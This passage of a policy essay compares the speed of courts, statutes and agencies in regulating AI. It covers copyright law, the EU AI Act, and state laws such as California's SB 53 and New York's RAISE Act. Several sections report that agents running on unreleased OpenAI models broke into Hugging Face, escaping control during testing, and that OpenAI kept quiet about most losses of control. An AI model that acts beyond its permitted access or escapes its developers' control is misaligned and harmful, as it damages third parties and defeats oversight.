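But the judges reviewed what officials had done and did not decide how safe a model must be or what tests a developer must run. If a future regulator blocked the release of a dangerous model, the developer could challenge the decision by the same fast route, while people who wanted a court to restrict the model in the first place would have to use the slow one. The September ruling could also work against safety. A developer that can change or withdraw a model after delivery can fix a dangerous flaw, but the majority treated a similar ability as a reason to distrust the supplier.

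### Who controls OpenAI

A court could change who runs an AI company instead of regulating its models. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued to stop it from becoming a more conventional business. The *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), which Musk and his AI company xAI filed, includes a claim for breach of charitable trust. Such a claim is based on the idea that people who give money for a public purpose are entitled to have it used for that purpose.

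Musk got no quick remedy. A federal judge denied him a preliminary injunction in 2025, Law360 reported. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, declined to join the suit because his office didn't see how it served the public interest (Mathew, 2025, *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The case went to trial in spring 2026, about six months after OpenAI had finished restructuring.

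The attorneys general of California and Delaware changed more at OpenAI without a trial. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI dropped a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. Musk's suit may have added to the pressure, but the attorneys general could have sued to block the restructuring. That October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reached a binding agreement with the company. It required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The committee can stop a release, which no court has done.

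In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to reopen the agreement, citing evidence from the trial of Musk's case about failures in OpenAI's governance, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

Two months later, agents running on unreleased OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. The committee's power to stop a release was of little use against a model still in testing. Bonta had also lost his best leverage when he let the restructuring go ahead, so he had to sue to get stronger commitments.

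## How fast legislatures and regulators have moved

Between the complaint and the appeal ruling in *Ross*, the European Union proposed its AI Act, passed it, postponed part of it and began to enforce another part. Even so, the EU took more than five years to get from the proposal to the first enforcement step. Apart from *Ross*, no AI copyright suit has taken that long to produce a ruling.

For a statute, the closest equivalent to docket time is the period from the bill's introduction to the day people first have to obey it. Enforcement can begin later.

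### Four copyright statutes

Congress began work in 1955 on what became the Copyright Act of 1976. The Copyright Office wrote studies and a report, legislators introduced a full bill in 1964, and the House passed a version in 1967. The bill then stalled in the Senate, largely over cable television. The Supreme Court decided both cable cases and the photocopying case during the revision, so the courts ruled on those subjects before Congress legislated on them. People were still using both technologies when the Act took effect in 1978.

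The Copyright Act of 1976 took 21 years to produce and still didn't settle how copyright applied to computers. It left the old law on computers in place until a commission could report, and Congress added rules for software in 1980. The drafters handled future storage media better. They defined a copy as an object in which a work is fixed "by any method now known or later developed", which ruled out the argument that had won the piano roll case.

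Judges have sometimes largely settled a question before Congress acted. McKeown describes a 1911 case in which the Supreme Court held that a silent film of *Ben-Hur* infringed the right to dramatise the novel, even though the copyright statute didn't mention films. Congress added films to the statute a year later.

Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 before any court had ruled, but the Act was too closely tied to one design. Digital audio tape, which could make near-perfect copies of a CD, went on sale in Japan in 1987. Songwriters and music publishers sued Sony in 1990, and the two sides settled the next year by agreeing to support a bill. The Act required makers of digital recorders to pay a royalty and fit a circuit that blocked copies of copies. But few consumers bought the tape. In June 1999, the month Napster launched, the Ninth Circuit held that the Act didn't cover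 a portable MP3 player, because the player copied songs from a computer and computers fell outside the Act's definitions.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act took about three years from a government report in 1995 to enactment in 1998. Trial judges had already disagreed about whether online services are liable for what their users post, but the Act's safe harbour from that liability came before the big internet cases. Websites still rely on it. The Act also bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, but it lets the Librarian of Congress grant exemptions every three years, so Congress did not have to foresee every use that might need one. In 2021, for example, the Librarian exempted university researchers who break the locks on films and e-books to analyse them by computer.

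The Music Modernization Act was the quickest, taking under ten months from introduction in December 2017 to signature in October 2018. Songwriters, publishers and streaming services had largely agreed on it in advance, partly because lawsuits were becoming expensive for the services.

| Statute | Work began | Enacted | Led or followed the courts | Technology still in use when it took effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
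| Copyright Act | 1955 | 1976 | Followed on cable and photocopying | Yes |
| Audio Home Recording Act | 1987 | 1992 | Led; the only major suit had settled | Barely, among consumers |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act | 1995 | 1998 | Followed trial rulings, led the appeals courts | Yes |
| Music Modernization Act | 2017 | 2018 | Followed lawsuits, most of which had settled | Yes |

### Exceptions for data mining

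Three legislatures dealt with text and data mining before ChatGPT existed. Japan amended its copyright law in 2018, the EU adopted a directive in 2019 and Singapore passed a new Copyright Act in 2021. Legislators mainly had research, search engines and data analysis in mind, but the wording is broad enough to cover at least some AI training.

| Place | Who may copy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Anyone who isn't copying the work to enjoy its expression | The copying must not unreasonably harm the copyright owner |
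| European Union | Anyone with lawful access | Owners can opt out, except against research bodies |
| Singapore | Anyone with lawful access | The copier may use the copy only for computational analysis |

The exceptions gave developers in all three places a better starting position than American developers have. A US developer has to defend training under four open-ended factors, while a Japanese developer can point to a provision that plainly allows much of it. The courts were left with narrower but still substantial questions.

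In the EU, much of the dispute is about how an owner opts out. For online material, the directive requires the opt-out to be machine-readable. A German photographer sued LAION, a nonprofit with a dataset of image links that developers have used to train image generators. The website that carried his picture had banned automated copying in its terms of use. He lost in 2024, and again on appeal in December 2025, when the judges held that an ordinary English sentence had not been machine-readable in 2021. But a language model can read such a sentence easily, so the same words might well count as an opt-out today, even though the directive's wording hasn't changed.

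The GEMA ruling in Munich exposed another gap, over lyrics that a model has memorised. In Japan, three newspapers sued the AI search company Perplexity in August 2025, mainly over the copying and display of articles in its answers. Japan's provision, written in 2018, doesn't clearly address this kind of retrieval. In all of these places, legislators answered the general question about analysing works by computer years before American judges reached it, but they left courts to decide what happens when a system shows a reader part of a work.

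### Leaving AI training to American judges

In its March 2026 recommendations for a federal AI law, the White House said it believed that training AI on copyrighted work doesn't infringe copyright, but it advised Congress to let the courts decide. At an Axios discussion that month, Graham Ryan said he expected at least three fair use decisions in 2026 with implications beyond the parties, including one in the Ross appeal.

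Leaving the question to judges was not neutral, because the Justice Department then backed OpenAI and Microsoft in the New York case. Congress could still create a compulsory licence after the appeals, as it did for piano rolls and cable television.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate uses of AI, with the strictest duties for dangerous uses such as hiring or policing. The proposal contained almost nothing on general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating, and in 2023 they added duties for the developers of such models. The Act became law in mid-2024. Slow bills have an advantage over slow lawsuits in this respect, because legislators can amend a pending bill to cover a newer product, while a judge normally can't start again with one after the evidence has closed.

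Developers of general-purpose models had to comply with the EU AI Act from 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office couldn't enforce their duties for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office has a small staff for this work. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety in the spring.

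The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By 1 September it had written to more than 30 companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the letters as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. That month, a Commission spokesman warned that it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

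The EU has delayed other parts of the Act. The duties for high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, and the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Most of these duties now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start in August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU gained time without fixing what she sees as excessive demands.

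National governments weren't ready either. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight EU member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcement, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

The same amendment shows that the EU can also act quickly. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. Legislators added the ban, which was not in the Commission's proposal, after Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, produced such images around the turn of the year. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced the ban's approval in June, and it applied from 2 December, less than a year after Grok produced the images.

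### California's two attempts

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, and 30% for repeat violations. Both chambers passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice.

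Their report appeared in June 2025. On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, around its recommendations, according to his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it 82 days later, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Counting from the first bill, California took 23 months to put a frontier AI law into force. Over that period, METR's measure of AI ability would have grown about tenfold at the slower of its two doubling rates and about 41-fold at the faster one.

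SB 53 is much weaker than the bill Newsom vetoed. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that developers get 15 days to report an incident and that penalties are capped at $1 million per violation. At Anthropic's revenue rate in March 2026, $1 million is about half an hour's income, while a fine at the EU's rate of 3% of annual revenue would be around $600 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

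### New York, Illinois and Colorado

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months after its introduction. That version would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains that the changes removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fine for a repeat violation to $3 million. But developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a state agency can write further reporting rules. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG.

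Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that closely mirrors the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also requires the largest developers to pay for an independent audit every year. California legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing the bill.

Colorado was the fastest state to pass an AI law but one of the slowest to apply it. Its AI Act, which covers discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending, went from introduction to signature in five weeks in spring 2024. The governor asked for changes when he signed it. Legislators delayed the start date from February to June 2026, then replaced the Act with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. Businesses have therefore had nearly three years of uncertainty about a rule that has not yet taken effect.

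| Law | Proposed | Enacted | Applies from | First enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021; duties added 2023 | June 2024 | August 2025 | Information requests, August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 (first set for August 2026) | Not yet possible |
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed, September 2024 | n/a | n/a |
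| California SB 53 | January 2025; safety duties added July 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | None announced |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | Not yet possible |
| Colorado AI Act and its replacement | April 2024 | May 2024 | January 2027 (first set for February 2026) | Not yet possible |

*As of early December 2026.*

### Congress and preemption

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety. It has put much of its effort into preemption, the use of federal law to override state law. In July 2025 the Senate dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their federal funding. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the laws in California, New York and Illinois stand unless a court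 or Congress overrides them.

Several draft bills would combine federal duties with preemption of state law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released one that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states from regulating model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.

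Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while also overriding state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill later that month for a permanent AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. These were among dozens of AI bills in the two chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). None of the proposals described here had become law by early December.

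The executive branch has moved faster. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected users access to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the White House considered requiring a government review before companies release such models, but settled in June for a voluntary one. On 12 June, about two months after Mythos appeared, the government also used export controls to block people who weren't US citizens from Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. That was far quicker than any of the bills, but the controls restricted who could use the models and didn't set a safety standard for building them.

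### Why some laws moved quickly

States moved fastest when their bills required little that AI companies weren't already doing. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, twenty AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic later proposed that legislators require something similar. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that states also turned from liability to transparency after the veto of SB 1047.

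States also saved time by copying one another. New York ended up with most of California's text, and Illinois could start from both. Illinois added audits, which shows that states that copy don't have to settle for the weakest version. Judges also borrow from one another, but a court can't adopt another court's rule until someone brings it a suitable case.

SB 53's sponsor, Wiener, was unusually persistent. He had already taken one bill through both chambers, knew which provisions the governor would reject, and could base the second bill on advice the governor had commissioned. Congress has several competing drafts but no sponsor in a similar position.

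Incidents speed up government action, but more reliably for orders than for statutes. On 18 September, 59 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Newsom told state agencies to reconsider kill switches, mandatory outside checks and wider incident reporting. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that this revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The agencies' recommendations were due in mid-November, but making them binding on companies will generally require new legislation. A California bill usually takes effect the following January, and an earlier start normally requires a two-thirds vote, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Alongside his lawsuit, Bonta has joined a state senator in proposing "speed limits" on AI development, as CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce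 bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports.

None of this helps much with AI training. The Audio Home Recording Act and the Music Modernization Act both passed after the main industries had made a deal. Publishers and AI developers have made many private deals, but they don't agree on whether developers need permission for training.

### What the laws require, and whether companies comply

The state laws impose some duties that no US court has ordered an AI developer to perform. Under SB 53, a company that has more than $500 million in annual revenue and has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk. It must also publish a report on a frontier model before releasing it and tell the state about serious incidents, and it may not punish employees who warn of danger. The laws also cover models that developers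 use only internally, which are hard to reach through private lawsuits.

But the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that SB 53 sets no particular standard for the disclosures. A developer has to explain whether and how it manages the risks, so it could comply by honestly describing poor precautions. The duty would still have some force because the attorney general can seek penalties for false or misleading statements (McGuireWoods, 2025). A published framework also gives the state something to quote in a lawsuit.

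The incident rules in SB 53, California's first AI safety law, didn't cover the first attack that tested them. The law defines a critical safety incident to include "loss of control of a foundation model causing death or bodily injury", as quoted by the law firm Goodwin (2025). Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold. When the state sued, it had to rely on much older laws.

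The EU may have a similar gap. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing, since most of its duties concern models that companies put on the market. Despite this uncertainty, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after judging what they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

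There is little evidence on whether companies comply. California won't publish its first anonymised summary of incident reports until 2027, so outsiders can't tell how many companies have filed. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, but doesn't establish whether the EU heard before the public did. On copyright, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* finds that several large developers have been slow to disclose what they trained on. In the United States, Moses complains that companies' risk reports understate threats and leave out important incidents, and OpenAI had indeed kept quiet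 about most of its losses of control.

Supporters of the state laws might reply that the laws are meant to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to learn about the risks before writing stricter rules, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This argument resembles the case for waiting, except that the evidence comes from disclosure instead of discovery in lawsuits. It works only if companies have to report the incidents that matter, and SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the most important incident of the law's first year.

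### Courts, statutes and agencies compared

The times in the table run from the complaint for courts, from the bill or proposal for statutes, and from an event or the start of the agency's powers for agencies. Agencies look quickest partly because their times leave out the years a legislature spent giving them those powers.

How easy a rule is to revise also depends on how the legislature wrote it. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), California's technology department can recommend a new threshold every year, but only the legislature can adopt it. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can apply the strictest duties to a smaller model by designating it.

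| Route | Time to first rule | Time to first enforcement | Coverage | Ease of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | 10 months to almost 5 years for a trial ruling on AI training; 77 months for the first appeal precedent | Weeks for an urgent injunction; often years otherwise | The parties, or one circuit after a published appeal | A later court can distinguish a precedent, but needs a suitable case |
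| Statutes | From 5 weeks (Colorado) to 21 years (Copyright Act of 1976) to enact, then up to 3 years to apply | 64 months for the EU's rules on models; none announced in SB 53's first 11 months | Everyone in the jurisdiction who meets the conditions | Needs another statute; the EU's 2026 amendment took 8 months |
| Agencies | About 2 months for the export controls on Mythos | 22 days after the AI Office's powers began | Everyone the parent statute covers | New rules or guidance, within the limits of the statute |
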